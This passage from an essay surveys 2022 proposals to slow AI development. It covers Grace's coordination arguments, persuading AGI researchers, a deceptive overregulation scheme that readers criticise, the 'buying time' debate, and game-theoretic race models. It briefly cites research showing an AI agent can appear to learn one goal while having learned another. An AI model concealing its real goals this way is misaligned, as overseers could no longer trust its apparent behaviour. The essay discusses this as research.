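Grace cited a precedent for much of this from around 1940, when the physicist Leo Szilárd and some colleagues wanted to keep their nuclear research from helping Germany. Authors sent papers to journals to establish credit for their findings, but asked the editors to delay publication indefinitely. Szilárd also suggested offering researchers funding in place of credit, and circulating important papers among only a few people. Grace was not sure whether anyone had used the funding idea.

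By the time of the Hear This Idea interview, she was less sure about secrecy. Withholding a method probably slows other researchers down, but announcing a success without the method may speed them up, since something is often easier to do once you know it is possible. This would be a problem for her journal if its announcements revealed what the authors had achieved. Secrecy also keeps the public from learning what AI can do and worrying accordingly.

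She had similar doubts about delaying releases. If progress depends on how much hardware exists and how cheap it is, a company that doesn't build its next model may only keep everyone from seeing how far AI has progressed. So the measures are not interchangeable, and some could make matters worse.

In 2023 she was most tempted by a more general approach, getting a lot of people to understand the situation and worry about it. She thought that well-meaning people in different positions would notice opportunities near them that a central planner would miss. The idea is attractive if most of the available actions help, but riskier if many of them backfire, as she thought some delays might, because worried people will not all pick the good ones.

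### Coordination without a treaty

Most of these measures need many people to act in roughly the same way, which Grace's critics thought was hopeless. She believed they were picturing a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the others, whatever the others do, although all would be better off cooperating. In that case, cooperation would require exceptional virtue from the whole world or a very strong treaty. Grace did not think even that was hopeless, and gave the limits on the spread of nuclear weapons as an example. But she pointed out that people often end up doing the same thing without any agreement.

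Practically everyone avoids eating sand without a treaty forbidding it, because they know it is bad for them. Grace argued that if AI is likely enough to kill everyone that building it is a bad deal even for its builder, then accurate information could be most of what the world needs to avoid building it. She allowed that the world would still have to deal with irrational people and people with unusual values.

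Her other examples involve social pressure. People who find Victorian clothes prettier and would like to wear them don't do so in the street because it isn't socially acceptable. Stigma keeps some people away from bestiality even though they see nothing immoral in it. People enforce norms about acceptable speech partly to avoid being shamed themselves, so even a small number of true believers could keep such a norm going. Local regulation might spread in a similar way if governments have similar interests or copy each other, and would then amount to a worldwide policy without anyone negotiating one.

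A reader of the essay pointed out that sand is a poor model for AI in one important respect, because no amount of sand is good for you, but a slightly better AI system usually is. The reader suggested asking instead whether to build an AI 1% better than the current best. Most of the time this goes well, and you get prettier pictures or better predictions of how proteins fold. At some point one of these steps kills everyone, but nobody knows which one, and most people's guesses will be wrong.

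Some invented numbers illustrate how bad this could be. If each small improvement earns its maker a fortune and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending the world, a selfish but perfectly well-informed person might still make one. A hundred such improvements would carry a total risk of about 9.5%. Now suppose the next improvement is certain to be fatal, and ten companies judge it independently, each with a 90% chance of realising the danger. The chance that all ten realise it is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so at least one will probably go ahead. The reader made the same point with an example of ninety-nine cautious laboratories and one confident one.

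Better information helps a lot with the second problem. If each of the ten companies has a 99% chance of recognising the fatal step, all ten hold back about 90% of the time. But better information doesn't help with the first problem, where everyone already knows the risk and some accept it. Grace's sand example therefore applies only when the next step is clearly not worth the risk for whoever takes it.

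Her best answer is probably to rely on her other examples and to act early. Stigma works on things people want to do, even if they disagree about where the danger begins. Precautions agreed in advance would also give companies a definite place to stop, so they would not have to guess while competing. In the Hear This Idea interview, she said it is probably easier to slow a technology before particular people stand to make a lot of money from it next year. She also thought a brief early slowdown would be good practice, because people would then know it was possible.

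This supports the claim that coordination needn't involve a treaty, but not the suggestion that it might be easy. A company that turns down a profitable model gives up much more than a person who chooses not to wear a Victorian coat, so the restraint on human genetic modification supports Grace's view much better than her examples of clothes and sand. The benefit of acting early also shrinks as companies begin to make money from AI.

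### The charge of defection

Alexander and Byrnes had both worried about turning AI researchers against the safety community, and some people described pushing for slower progress as "defecting" against friends. Grace objected to the word because most AI researchers presumably don't want to destroy the world, and many agree that AI is a serious risk. She saw asking for caution as cooperating with them on something they want.

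She also thought that nobody has a moral right to endanger everyone else. She found it odd to call an arrangement cooperation when the safety community's part was to keep quiet about its real interests and the other side's part was to build dangerous AI. In her view, if anything here was defection, it was building machines that would plausibly destroy the world, or standing by while it happened.

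She admitted that this would be more complicated if the builders were confident that their work was safe and she disagreed. But the surveyed researchers saw a real chance of extinction, so she doubted that any responsible person could be very confident. She also worried that the word itself did harm. If you describe every evening with your friends as cheating on your partner, your partner may start to feel hurt, even though seeing friends is fine.

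Grace's reply to the moral charge is convincing. She acknowledged the practical worry that people who control AI development might respond badly, but said the honest way to describe it is "we might get punished". Alexander's concerns were mostly practical too, since people can lose allies even when they have done nothing wrong.

### Who "we" are

Grace answered the practical worry by saying that somebody else could push for a slowdown. She had long been irritated by people who talk about what "we" should do without saying who they mean. In this debate, she thought, they usually meant the AI safety community, the United States, themselves, or themselves and their readers. If pushing for a slowdown would damage the safety community's friendships, she argued, that is at most a reason for that community not to push. Many other people have a stake in not dying and have no such friendships to protect.

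She applied the same reasoning to countries. Suppose the United States would pass laws to reduce the risk from AI but feels unable to because it expects China to press ahead. China is then well placed to propose that both countries slow down, because the United States would agree. Someone in Berkeley who notices this could try telling people in China. She had recently written to about a thousand machine-learning researchers in Asia, of whom perhaps a hundred replied, and she found dealing with them much like dealing with people in the United States.

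Grace wrote that an American probably has more influence at home than in Estonia, but not infinitely more. Her general rule was that if someone has a good option, anyone who can get a message to them probably has one too.

The rule is a useful answer to people who give up too early, but it is a bit too optimistic, because outsiders have their own aims. One reader argued that campaigners for privacy or against discrimination, if they think extinction from AI is nonsense, will ask governments for privacy laws and fairness rules, but won't ask them to stop a company from going from $10 million to $10 billion worth of chips to train a model. Another reader replied that some movements already thought the companies' rapid scaling of AI was harmful, and needed no argument about extinction to oppose it.

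Both could be right about different groups. But anyone who hands the job to another "we" has to accept what that group wants, and an alliance that safety researchers organised behind the scenes might annoy the AI companies nearly as much as an open campaign.

### Crude regulation

Grace was not very worried that these allies, or the regulators they persuaded, would misunderstand AI. She thought that people may need to understand a particular thing to speed it up, but that ignorant rules slow down broad areas of activity every day, usually by accident. She also thought the public could do a lot to hold back genetic engineering just by disliking it, without knowing how it works. She compared this to wrecking a car or a conversation, which takes much less understanding than making one go well. So she tentatively expected that even badly aimed efforts to slow things related to AI would slow AI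 on the whole.

Grace wrote that she was not against technology. She wanted people to choose good technologies over bad ones, and thought that leaving world-destroying AI out of a vision of the future was no more Luddite than refusing radioactive toothpaste. She hoped that narrow AI systems in medicine and anti-aging research might give people alive now some of the benefits they were counting on from AGI, though she noted that others disagreed.

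A reader saw a tension between these two parts of the essay, because telling good technologies from bad ones takes discernment, which crude rules lack. A regulator who doesn't understand AI may well block the medical system along with the dangerous one, and might even block only the medical one. Another reader noted that people had stopped much of the development of nuclear power but had done comparatively little to prevent the development of nuclear weapons.

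A crude rule could also fail to slow AGI at all. One reader weakly guessed that a ban on training runs costing more than $10 million would bring AGI slightly closer, because researchers would turn from building bigger models to inventing better algorithms. This isn't a strong argument, as the reader admitted, but it shows that a rule can slow AI in general without slowing the work that matters.

Grace could answer that a blunt slowdown would delay good technologies, whereas extinction would end them. She thought any delay to AI would probably be finite, and found the fear of a permanent halt so wild that she suspected she was missing some of the reasoning behind it. Many of the measures on her list are also fairly precise, such as moving money from systems that nobody understands to research on understanding them. People could use those measures where possible and blunt rules only where they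 had nothing better.

This is a reasonable answer for someone who fears extinction, but a finite delay can do great harm, as her own strep A example shows. If the disease kills 500,000 people a year, a pointless thirty-year delay is terrible even if an earlier vaccine would have prevented only a small fraction of those deaths.

Whether a delay is worth the harm it causes depends on how much safety it adds. With eight billion people alive, cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average. A blunt rule that caused two million deaths by delaying medicine would be well worth it. If the rule cut the chance by only a hundredth of a point, it would save 800,000 lives on average and do more harm than good, at least if you count only people alive today. Grace's argument about crude rules shows that slowing AI may be easier than it looks, but it doesn't include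 this calculation.

### The "can't do attitude"

After answering many objections, Grace wondered why people kept raising them. She compared it to asking a friend to go to the beach. Some friends say yes and make it happen even if you have no towels, no transport and no beach. Others say that a package is coming later, that it might be windy and that their jacket needs washing. Once you have solved all of this, they notice it will soon be dinner time. She called this a "can't do attitude", and thought people in AI safety had it about slowing AI down. If Yudkowsky had felt the same way about alignment in 2005, she wrote, he would have noticed the obstacles and gone home, and there would be no AI safety community.

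She suggested several motives for it, some of them sympathetic. People who hoped AI would give them an extremely long life might find it painful to support a delay they would not live through. Others loved technology and hated siding with the Luddites, or found building minds too interesting to oppose. And many people just dislike getting in the way of someone else's work.

An objection raised from one of these motives can still be right, and sometimes is. One reader also offered a simpler explanation for the reluctance, that people with certain employers could lose a promotion or a job just for associating with opponents of AI research. Someone in that position may want a slowdown very much and still find reasons not to discuss one.

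Her diagnosis is most useful when checked against a particular conversation. If answering a person's objection makes them more interested in slowing AI, the objection was probably what was stopping them, but probably not if they immediately raise another, and then another. Grace reported that people tended to move towards her view when she argued with them in person, which suggests that at least some of them could be persuaded by answering their objections.

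## Other 2022 proposals to delay advanced AI

Grace mostly left open who should do the persuading and whom they should approach first, but other writers that year were more specific. lc wanted people to talk leading AGI researchers out of their work. The "underexplored strategy" essay proposed hindering the field with heavy regulation, and three alignment researchers wanted about half of their colleagues to switch to working on delay. lc's essay was more popular than Grace's on LessWrong, with 687 points to 558 on the forum's topic page, *Slowing Down AI*.

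### Talking researchers out of it

lc started from the pessimists' premise. If alignment research is going to fail, what remains is to keep anyone from building AGI for as long as possible. lc's model was Israel's long effort to hold back Iran's nuclear programme, in which every delay counts as a success even though none is final. One reader remarked that nonviolence is not the first thing Israel's methods bring to mind, but lc was proposing conversations. The same reader took lc to believe that delaying AI by even an hour would be a considerable moral victory. If AGI really is going to kill everyone, an hour's delay gives eight billion people about 900,000 extra years of life between them, so this is less silly than it sounds.

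Iran has a limited number of nuclear engineers and centrifuges, but a critic of the analogy thought AI had an unlimited supply of GPUs and of researchers in neighbouring fields who could retrain. Someone else replied that chips, laboratories and money are all finite, and that talented people are the scarcest of all. A defender of the strategy added that the big advances of the previous decade had come more from research and spending at a few companies than from cheaper computing. The strategy depends heavily on this claim. Persuading ten people could matter a great deal if a few dozen are responsible for much of the progress, but if cheaper chips are responsible, employers will replace those ten with little disruption.

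lc saw an advantage in approaching people who already worked at DeepMind or OpenAI. Warning the general public about AGI may give some ambitious person the idea of building it, but these researchers had already had that idea. A reader doubted that this made the conversations harmless. Someone who works on AGI only in the sense of adjusting algorithms to score better on benchmarks might start to pursue it more directly after hearing how powerful it could be.

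Steven Byrnes, whose pessimism about regulation Grace later quoted, wrote the top comment on lc's essay. He imagined a "doomer" who scolds a capabilities researcher for hastening the apocalypse and demands that the researcher join in opposing knowledge and progress. The researcher tells the doomer to go away. When someone later makes a better version of the argument, the researcher dismisses it as something stupid they have already heard. Byrnes wanted people to treat these researchers as future allies and win them over gently, with arguments that started from their existing views. He thought lc's conversation at EleutherAI had probably gone all right because the people there already believed in the danger. lc agreed, and said that was why the approach had been so direct.

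Other readers gave examples of persuasion backfiring. One had watched passionate, brilliant advocates of cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, make it look even more fringe. Another returned to the example of Iran, where the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita's computer models had predicted that sanctions would destroy the domestic opposition to nuclear weapons. lc had dismissed the worry about hardening the Iranians as an unsatisfying reason to do nothing. Though it is a poor reason to do nothing, the worry is a fair reason to choose advocates carefully, because every clumsy attempt makes the next one harder.

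Another common worry was that the most conscientious researchers would leave first. lc did not want to remove anyone who was really working on alignment at DeepMind. lc thought the other researchers' good intentions mattered little if they were speeding up AGI, and compared keeping them there to leaving Iranian nuclear scientists in their jobs to restrain more radical colleagues. lc also expected many conversations to succeed partially, with a researcher becoming worried but staying out of inertia, then pushing the company towards alignment work and building in safeguards. This is a good answer to the worry, because the company keeps a conscientious employee who is now more cautious, but it is a different plan from getting researchers to stop.

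Several readers offered to join an organisation along these lines, and one circulated a spreadsheet so that they could find each other. Another urged lc to submit the idea to the Future Fund, whose competition for project ideas had technically closed, and lc planned to write something up that day. The Future Fund was a grant-making programme funded by FTX, which collapsed in November.

### Deliberate overregulation

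*Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment strategy* appeared under the pseudonym Norman Borlaug, presumably taken from the agronomist who bred high-yielding wheat. The essay's exact date is uncertain. It links to a *New York Times* article of 5 April 2022, so it appeared no earlier than that day. LessWrong seems to have given it a new date later, because one commenter noted that it had first appeared roughly a year before.

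Borlaug said he was writing in anger. He compared AI companies to the wartime atomic bomb project, saying that in both, clever people worked on something terrible because everyone around them did. He argued that every alignment plan needed time, and the forecasts he cited put AGI about 13 years away, yet he knew nobody working to slow capabilities down.

He thought this was a waste, because modern societies are extremely good at holding things back with bad rules. His examples included American zoning laws, which a few thousand people at council meetings had used to block housing, and aerospace contracts that guarantee a profit equal to a fixed percentage of costs. He argued that those contracts were why nobody had returned to the Moon in over fifty years.

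His plan for AI was detailed:

- Congress would create a committee on "AI bias and public welfare" to approve new machine-learning models before anyone deployed them.
- Universities would make researchers show that a system was harmless before publishing, and would add requirements after each embarrassment.
- A publicity campaign would concentrate on racist systems and lost jobs. He suggested a television interview with the family of a man who lost his job to AI, turned to fentanyl and died.
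- Think tanks would supply congressional staff with papers about harms to groups that each politician already cared about.
- Effective altruists from China, ideally with connections in the Communist Party, would do similar work there.

He expected other countries to follow American law, since governments had copied each other during the COVID pandemic even when this cost lives.

One of his examples supports the opposite conclusion. Germany closed nuclear power stations because people thought them unsafe, and burned coal instead. A reader pointed out that if AI is like electricity generation as a whole, rather than like nuclear power, the German rules suppressed one form of the technology and favored a more dangerous form whose harms were less visible. A committee on AI bias could likewise favor a more dangerous system by approving one that was polite and unbiased but far more capable.

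The dishonesty bothered readers more, because Borlaug's committee would officially protect the public from bias while its promoters wanted it to delay AGI. One reader warned that a group known for supporting regulation on false grounds would lose people's trust and encourage its opponents to do the same. Another thought that anyone who stirred up the politics of AI without controlling the result was "summoning a beast", and that alignment researchers would be tempting targets for it. New safety organisations might struggle under the rules while large companies helped to write them. Borlaug had also explained the scheme on a public forum, although it worked best if nobody knew its purpose.

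A reader who also hated lying suggested a more honest version. Bias and unemployment are real problems, so people could campaign about them sincerely without pretending to have no other worries. This would avoid the deception, but a rule that reduces bias would not necessarily slow AGI.

Someone in the same discussion mentioned thoughtful safety people who believed, for reasons like Beckstead's, that earlier AI would lower the total risk of extinction. Another reader calculated how large other risks would have to be for this to be true. Suppose AGI in 2030 has a 60% chance of causing an existential disaster, and twenty more years of preparation would cut that to 50%. The chance of survival with AGI in 2030 is then 40%. Waiting until 2050 would be no better only if the chance of surviving all other dangers in the meantime were at most 80%, since 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Those dangers would therefore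 have to carry at least about a 10% risk of existential disaster per decade, and the reader knew of none that large. Beckstead's 14% figure from the 2008 conference covers the rest of the century, so it is much too low to justify hurrying under these assumptions.

Borlaug later gave up much of the plan. About a year after proposing it, he wrote that he had been quite emotional about the lack of effort and had thought less carefully about the topic at the time. He now preferred to require that new systems pass a set of safety tests and be reasonably interpretable, meaning that people can understand their inner workings. If enough people accepted the danger, he wanted a hard limit on the computing power used to train a model, with the limit falling over time to offset better algorithms. Supporters could defend these rules openly because the rules' stated purpose is their real purpose.

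### Buying time for the best researchers

The third proposal was aimed at alignment researchers. Thomas Larsen, Akash Wasil and Olivia Jimenez had recently been encouraging nearly every technical person they met to try to solve the core of the alignment problem. On 5 November they argued that many of these people should work on delaying advanced AI instead, in an essay that Wasil also posted on the EA Forum as *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* (Akash, 2022). They assumed that AGI would probably arrive within 5 to 15 years and that existing approaches to alignment were unlikely to work.

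Larsen and colleagues' main argument was that people's ability probably varies less at buying time than at alignment research. They thought the best alignment researchers might be more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one. Someone near the median who spends a year on research adds one median year of work. If the same person can delay AGI, everyone in the field gets the extra time, including the best researchers. They thought a typical participant in SERI MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers, could run a good experiment or explain a known problem clearly, but would probably not invent a new research agenda.

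They estimated that about 20% of alignment researchers were already buying time, and recommended raising the share to 40–60%. Among community-builders, who recruit and support new people, they wanted it to rise from about 10% to 20–40%. They thought people with a reasonable chance of becoming exceptional researchers should carry on with research.

If researchers move from research to buying time, the delay needed to make up for the lost research depends heavily on whether the best ones stay. In a hypothetical field of 300 people, 240 do research and 60 buy time, and then 90 researchers switch so that the two groups are equal. If all researchers are equally good, the field now does 150/240 of the research it did before, and AGI would have to take 60% longer to make up for the loss, or sixteen years instead of ten. If instead ten of the 240 are each as productive as a hundred median researchers,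 and all ten stay, research falls only from 1,230 units to 1,140, and a delay of less than ten months on a ten-year timeline is enough.

In this example, each of the ten is worth more than all 90 median researchers combined, so the mistake to avoid is moving one of them. The authors admitted that even among the top tenth of junior researchers, it was extremely hard to tell who would turn out to be exceptional. They thought it was relatively easy to tell who belonged in the top 10–20%, so a cautious version of their advice would be to move no one in that group.

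### How researchers would buy the time

Larsen and colleagues believed that AI companies would slow down if their leaders and staff were worried and had a practical way to respond. One of the projects they liked most, led by Beth Barnes, was developing tests for dangerous behaviour. A company would run the tests on a new model, see something frightening and delay its release. If the results were compelling enough, several companies might slow down, perhaps by years.

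They also wanted papers that made old theoretical worries concrete, such as one by Lauro Langosco and colleagues showing that an AI agent can appear to learn one goal when it has learned another. Another proposal was for companies to publish less. Google's researchers had reported that a change to the structure of PaLM, their large language model, made it 15% faster, so rivals could make the same change to their own models.

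A week later the trio gave a longer list in *Ways to buy time* (Orpheus16, Olive Branch and Larsen, 2022). The list included private conversations with AGI researchers, events where they could meet alignment researchers, and detailed criticism of companies' alignment plans. Many people building AGI knew about the alignment problem but thought current methods would solve it, so showing them where those methods fail might make them more cautious.

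Much of the work of buying time is alignment research aimed at a different audience. One reader thought close to half of the alignment community was already buying time by the authors' definition, which included safety staff at AI companies and people who demonstrate failures in existing models. If so, most of the change the authors wanted had already happened. Another reader suggested calling the work "persuading AI researchers", which describes the direct work more clearly.

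### Linch's calculation

The day after Akash posted the essay on the EA Forum, a user called Linch replied that perhaps 300 people worked on alignment and 30,000 on advancing AI. Linch reasoned that buying time was therefore, on average, about 100 times less efficient than alignment research, and that a person would need to be 100 times better at delaying AI than at alignment to justify switching.

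If alignment is a race between the people working on it and the people advancing AI, the amount of alignment research finished before AGI is roughly the number of alignment researchers multiplied by the years left. A new researcher increases the number of researchers by 1/300, or about 0.33%. Someone who cancels out the work of one person advancing AI increases the years left by about 1/30,000, or 0.0033%, a hundred times less.

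This assumes that everyone within each group contributes equally, and that a person buying time can on average offset the work of only one capabilities researcher. Larsen and colleagues rejected the first assumption, at least for alignment. Max Clarke, another commenter, guessed that only about 30 people were really advancing alignment and perhaps 3,000 were advancing capabilities. The ratio is still 100 to 1, but alignment would lose little if the other 270 people in the field switched to buying time. Each would have to influence only about eleven researchers to reach all 3,000, though Clarke called this a big if.

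A user called Emrik objected that the number of people advancing AI doesn't affect the comparison between alignment research and buying time, because it reduces the chance of success for both. An average alignment researcher among 300 does about 0.3% of the field's work. That person would do as much good by buying time if they delayed AGI by 0.3% of the time they spent trying, or about 29 hours for a year of effort.

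That is equivalent to being 100 times better, though it sounds much easier. If 30,000 people contribute equally, cancelling one person's work for a year delays AGI by about 17.5 minutes, so cancelling 100 people's work delays it by about 29 hours. Emrik's version makes it easier to see what would count as success. Ten people who spent a year persuading a company with 1,000 capabilities researchers to stop for a year would break even. They would do better if the company was well ahead of its rivals, and worse if others hired its staff.

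Linch answered that the number of opponents still matters, because delay goes against their interests and persuading more people takes more effort. By contrast, if making a model safe were as easy as installing free software, Linch expected all the major companies to do it, and perhaps even to be grateful. Emrik accepted these points, added that with more researchers, a good argument has more people to reach, and admitted to having lost track of the probabilities. Emrik had at first called the idea of giving everyone an extra year probably the most important thing they had read on the forum, but later became substantially less optimistic.

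None of the three authors replied to Linch there. A footnote in their essay gives a partial answer, estimating that one hour of an alignment researcher's time would yield between 1.5 and 5 quality-adjusted hours of research. In Linch's average case an hour yields about 0.01 hours, so the estimates differ by a factor of 150 to 500. The three were still revising their estimate and did not show how they reached it. They answered the objection that buying time might be impossible by saying that there was a lot nobody had tried. That is a good reason to try some of it, but far too weak to justify moving half of a small field.

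Linch's figure of 100 researchers is best understood as describing what a person has to achieve. Someone whom a laboratory's leaders listen to might well offset that many, but a new graduate who emails strangers about extinction risk probably won't.

### Harm from inexperienced people

The calculation also assumes that a failed attempt does no harm beyond wasting somebody's time. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the world would be a lot worse if more people followed the advice of Larsen and colleagues, although buying time was one of the best options he saw for himself. He expected full-time advocates to be tempted to exaggerate, which would drive away honest colleagues and confuse everyone about what alignment means. Telling people how powerful AGI would be also seemed to make many of them want to help build it. He thought a few capable people should work harder on buying time,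 but he was terrified of a community of 10,000 all trying it.

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, replied more bluntly that anyone this essay persuaded to switch was probably a poor choice for the more ambitious work it described. He saw much of that work as AI governance under a new name, done by people who had not bothered to find out what the existing field knew. Habryka disagreed with the last point because he had learned little from governance papers and considered the subject mostly unexplored.

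Clarke also thought failed advocacy was more dangerous than failed research, because it could ruin later cooperation with the rest of machine learning. Someone replied that technical work can also do harm, because a lot of progress in capabilities had come from projects that began as alignment work, such as OpenAI. But a researcher can at least keep a dangerous result private, while an advocate has already made an impression by the time anyone notices the mistake.

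The best evidence on this came from a comment on *Ways to buy time* by Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind. He had recently asked at least 19 people to make a case to him for working on AI alignment, and only two made one that he didn't think was clearly flawed. He guessed that about 50 people in the world could do it. InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model trained to follow instructions, basically did what its users wanted when it was able to, and many of the others he asked failed to explain why a larger version wouldn't do the same.

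This was a small, informal test with one judge, and Shah called his worldwide figure guesswork. But he was the sort of person these advocates would have to convince, and he already believed the problem was worth working on. He accepted that bad arguments might still frighten people into slowing down, but he disliked a plan that amounted to creating "a mass delusion of incorrect beliefs" and hoping the extra years would help. He also expected the most popular demonstration of an AI failure to be the one that spread most easily rather than the most accurate one.

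The authors had already conceded some of this, writing that they agreed with many of Habryka's concerns and asking people to contact them before doing anything risky. They thought one or two highly competent teams could organise all the events the field needed, and wanted most newcomers to demonstrate failures, write better explanations or find holes in alignment plans. Shah thought even this work did more harm than good if too many people did it badly. He recommended that people who wanted to set safety standards or coordinate between companies join a company's safety or governance team, where people know what is feasible.

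One reader replied to Shah that people might be able to learn to make a convincing case in one to three months. Shah thought this was possible but doubted that most people would try. His own experiment suggests that having would-be advocates argue with a sceptical expert would be an easy precaution to take before sending them to an AI company.

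## Whether AI development is a race worth running

Alexander's first reason for leaving AI progress alone was that slowing down would mean losing an arms race to somebody less careful. Grace questioned whether AI was an arms race at all, rather than accepting that it was and looking for a treaty to end it. In an arms race, each side gains by speeding up, whatever the other side does, but this may not be true of a technology that could kill the people who build it.

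### Grace's three games

She made the point with games in which two players each decide whether to build or pass. In the arms race, a player who builds weapons loses one unit. If only one player builds, that player takes ten units from the other. If both build, neither has an advantage. The tables below follow from her rules and list your payoff first.

| Arms race | The other builds | The other passes |
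|---|---|---|
| You build | −1, −1 | 9, −10 |
| You pass | −10, 9 | 0, 0 |

Each player does better by building, whatever the other does, so both build and each ends up one unit worse off than if neither had. This is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and Grace remarked that it is always better to get out of the game.

In the game she called the suicide race, everything is destroyed if either player builds the AI. Both players then lose ten units, and a player that builds also loses what it put into building.

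| Suicide race | The other builds | The other passes |
|---|---|---|
| You build | −11, −11 | −11, −10 |
| You pass | −10, −11 | 0, 0 |

Passing is now better whether or not the other player builds. If they build, you die anyway, and building too only wastes a unit. So for someone who thinks misaligned AI means near-certain death, the fact that others are building it is no reason to race.

Few people are that pessimistic, so Grace added a "safety-or-suicide race", in which there is a 50% chance of doom if anyone builds AI. If the players survive, the rules of the arms race apply. The expected payoffs are halfway between those of the other two games.

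| Safety-or-suicide race | The other builds | The other passes |
|---|---|---|
| You build | −6, −6 | −1, −10 |
| You pass | −10, −1 | 0, 0 |

In this game, each player does best by doing what the other does. If both build or both pass, neither gains by changing course alone, but everyone is much better off if both pass.

### How dangerous AI has to be

Grace noted that a low chance of doom turns this game back into the arms race and a high one turns it into the suicide race. She didn't calculate the thresholds, but they follow from her rules. If the chance of doom is p, a sole builder expects 9 − 20p, two builders expect −1 − 10p each, and a player who passes while the other builds gets −10. Building alone beats mutual passing when p is below 0.45, and building against a builder beats passing when p is below 0.9. So building is always best below 0.45, passing is always best above 0.9, and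 in between each player does best by copying the other.

In practice you rarely know what the other player will do. The following condition is also derived from Grace's payoffs and isn't in her essay. Suppose the other player passes with probability q. Building is worth q(9 − 20p) + (1 − q)(−1 − 10p) on average, and passing is worth −10(1 − q). Passing is better when

p(1 + q) > 0.9

At Grace's 50% chance of doom, passing is the better choice only if q, the probability that the rival holds back, is above 0.8. Someone who is 75% sure that a rival will hold back should still build, because the expected loss is 2.25 units from building and 2.5 from passing. This supports both sides of the debate, since it explains why sensible people who would love everyone to stop might race anyway, and why it is so valuable for them to talk to each other. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players gain by breaking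 a promise to pass, but here neither does, as long as each expects the other to keep it. Talking has to raise q above 0.8 to change the better choice, so an increase from 50% to 75% is not enough.

Grace made a weaker version of this point. She wrote that mutual restraint is often stable in such games, even when you would race if your opponent did. Holding back makes little sense if you know your opponent is wrongly racing anyway, but she thought combining restraint with communication was a good strategy in theory.

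The players may also disagree about p. If your rival puts it at 30%, they will build whatever you do, so you should build too, even if you put it at 80%. One optimistic player can therefore start a race even when the others are pessimistic. A LessWrong reader added that the danger probably grows as AI improves, so the players begin in an arms race and end in a suicide race without knowing when it changes.

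People often answered Grace by pointing out that AI companies plainly are racing. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) granted this, but denied that it makes racing in their interest. Grace noted that chess champions can play as hard as they like at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. She also compared AI developers to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. The distinction matters because people use the race to justify imposing heavy burdens on others and giving up on coordination, and both justifications require that the incentives favour racing.

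### Larger gains and greater fears

One reader objected that policymakers, and especially AI researchers, expect much more from AI than Grace's payoffs allow, and that rivals fear each other more. The objection about gains is fair. Real developers expect new medicines and a great deal of money, but in her tables AI only moves wealth from the loser to the winner, so two builders who both survive gain nothing.

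The complaint about fear is weaker, because defeat is already as bad as extinction in Grace's tables. A player who passes while the other builds loses ten units whether the rival wins or everybody dies. The same reader described people who think AI is less likely to turn on humanity than the Chinese Communist Party is to establish a permanent dictatorship. Their view is mostly a reason to choose a lower p, which the tables allow.

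Grace said that all her numbers were made up, and that human extinction isn't really ten times as bad as the cost of building powerful AI. The next table shows how much depends on her rules, using several variations that are not hers.

| Change to the rules | Building always pays below | Passing always pays above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 90% |
| If the world survives, any AI also gives each player 10 | 63% | 90% |
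| The winner takes 100 instead of 10 | 90% | 99% |
| Extinction costs 100 instead of 10 | 8.2% | 90% |
| Each builder adds a separate chance of doom | 45% | 68% |
| Extinction costs 100 and each builder adds a separate chance | 8.2% | 8.9% |

The objection is right that larger gains favour building. If the winner gets 100, racing is the best choice until the chance of extinction reaches 90%. But that payoff also implies that losing is ten times as bad as extinction, which hardly anyone believes. If extinction is instead ten times as bad as losing, starting a race is a mistake when the chance of extinction is above about 8%.

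If one builder is as dangerous as two, the 90% in the right-hand column stays the same however bad extinction is. In that case, if a rival is certain to build, you face the whole risk whether you join in or not, so only the prize matters. This is why "they will build it anyway" is such a powerful argument. It loses most of its force if a second project adds its own risk of disaster. In the last row, a 9% chance of doom is enough reason to refuse to join a race, even if your rival is certain to build. Two hurried projects are probably more dangerous than one, although a shared mistake about alignment could doom both, and then the risks would not be separate.

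### Grace's example with a 7% chance of doom

Grace's friends made a subtler argument for racing. They said there might be a small chance of surviving unaligned AI, and if the rival is going to build it anyway, it matters enormously who is in charge if people do survive. Grace asked whether they would do better to work on safety, since this would make the rival's AI safer too. They replied that the rival might not use the research, and might be foolish enough to use powerful technology to make bad values permanent, or "lock them in". Grace then built a spreadsheet to work through the argument.

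In her main model, two players, Alice and Bob, each divide their effort between safety and capabilities. Alice's chance of building AGI first rises with her capabilities effort relative to Bob's, along an S-shaped (logistic) curve. Each player's total safety is their own safety effort plus a fraction of the other's. Who wins and whether alignment succeeds determine how good the future is likely to be. In a second version, the players choose only their speed, and the amount of alignment work is fixed.

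Her example sounds like one in which you should obviously race:

- Unaligned AGI has a 7% chance of causing doom, and a further 7% chance of locking in something mediocre.
- A mediocre future is worth either 5% or −5% as much as utopia. You would always lock in the good kind, while your opponent has a 5% chance of locking in the bad kind.
- If AGI is aligned, you always reach the best outcome. Your opponent has a 5% chance of reaching a bad mediocre one instead.
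- Your opponent spends everything on capabilities and nothing on safety.
- If you do the same, you have a 50% chance of being first. If you spend everything on safety, you have none.
- Half of your safety work carries over to your opponent.

Grace found that you should still put everything into safety. Checking this requires also assuming that utopia is worth 100 and extinction 0, that the remaining 86% of unaligned outcomes are utopias, and that a player's total safety is the chance that their AGI is aligned.

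If you win with unaligned AGI, the future is worth 86 + 0.07 × 5, or 86.35. If your opponent does, it is worth about 86.32. If your opponent wins with aligned AGI, it is worth 95 − 0.05 × 5, or 94.75. Racing gives each of you an even chance of winning with unaligned AGI, for an average of about 86.3. With maximum safety effort, your opponent always wins but has a 50% chance of alignment, for an average of about 90.5. Grace's answer therefore holds, because you exchange a 50% chance of winning with unaligned AGI for a 50% chance that your opponent wins with aligned AGI.

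A mix of safety work and racing could be better than either extreme. If your chance of being first fell linearly as you moved effort into safety, the best choice would be about 95% safety, though it would be only trivially better than 100%. If your chance instead followed a logistic curve that starts at 50% and ends near zero, it would fall fastest at the beginning. Moving a little effort from safety back to racing would then add almost nothing to your chance of winning, so full safety would be better.

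How much of your safety work your opponent uses matters more. If they used only a tenth of it, the best split under the straight-line assumption would be about 56% of your effort on safety and the rest on trying to win. The friends' doubt about whether a rival would use the research is therefore a good objection to going as slowly as possible, but not to choosing safety over an all-out race.

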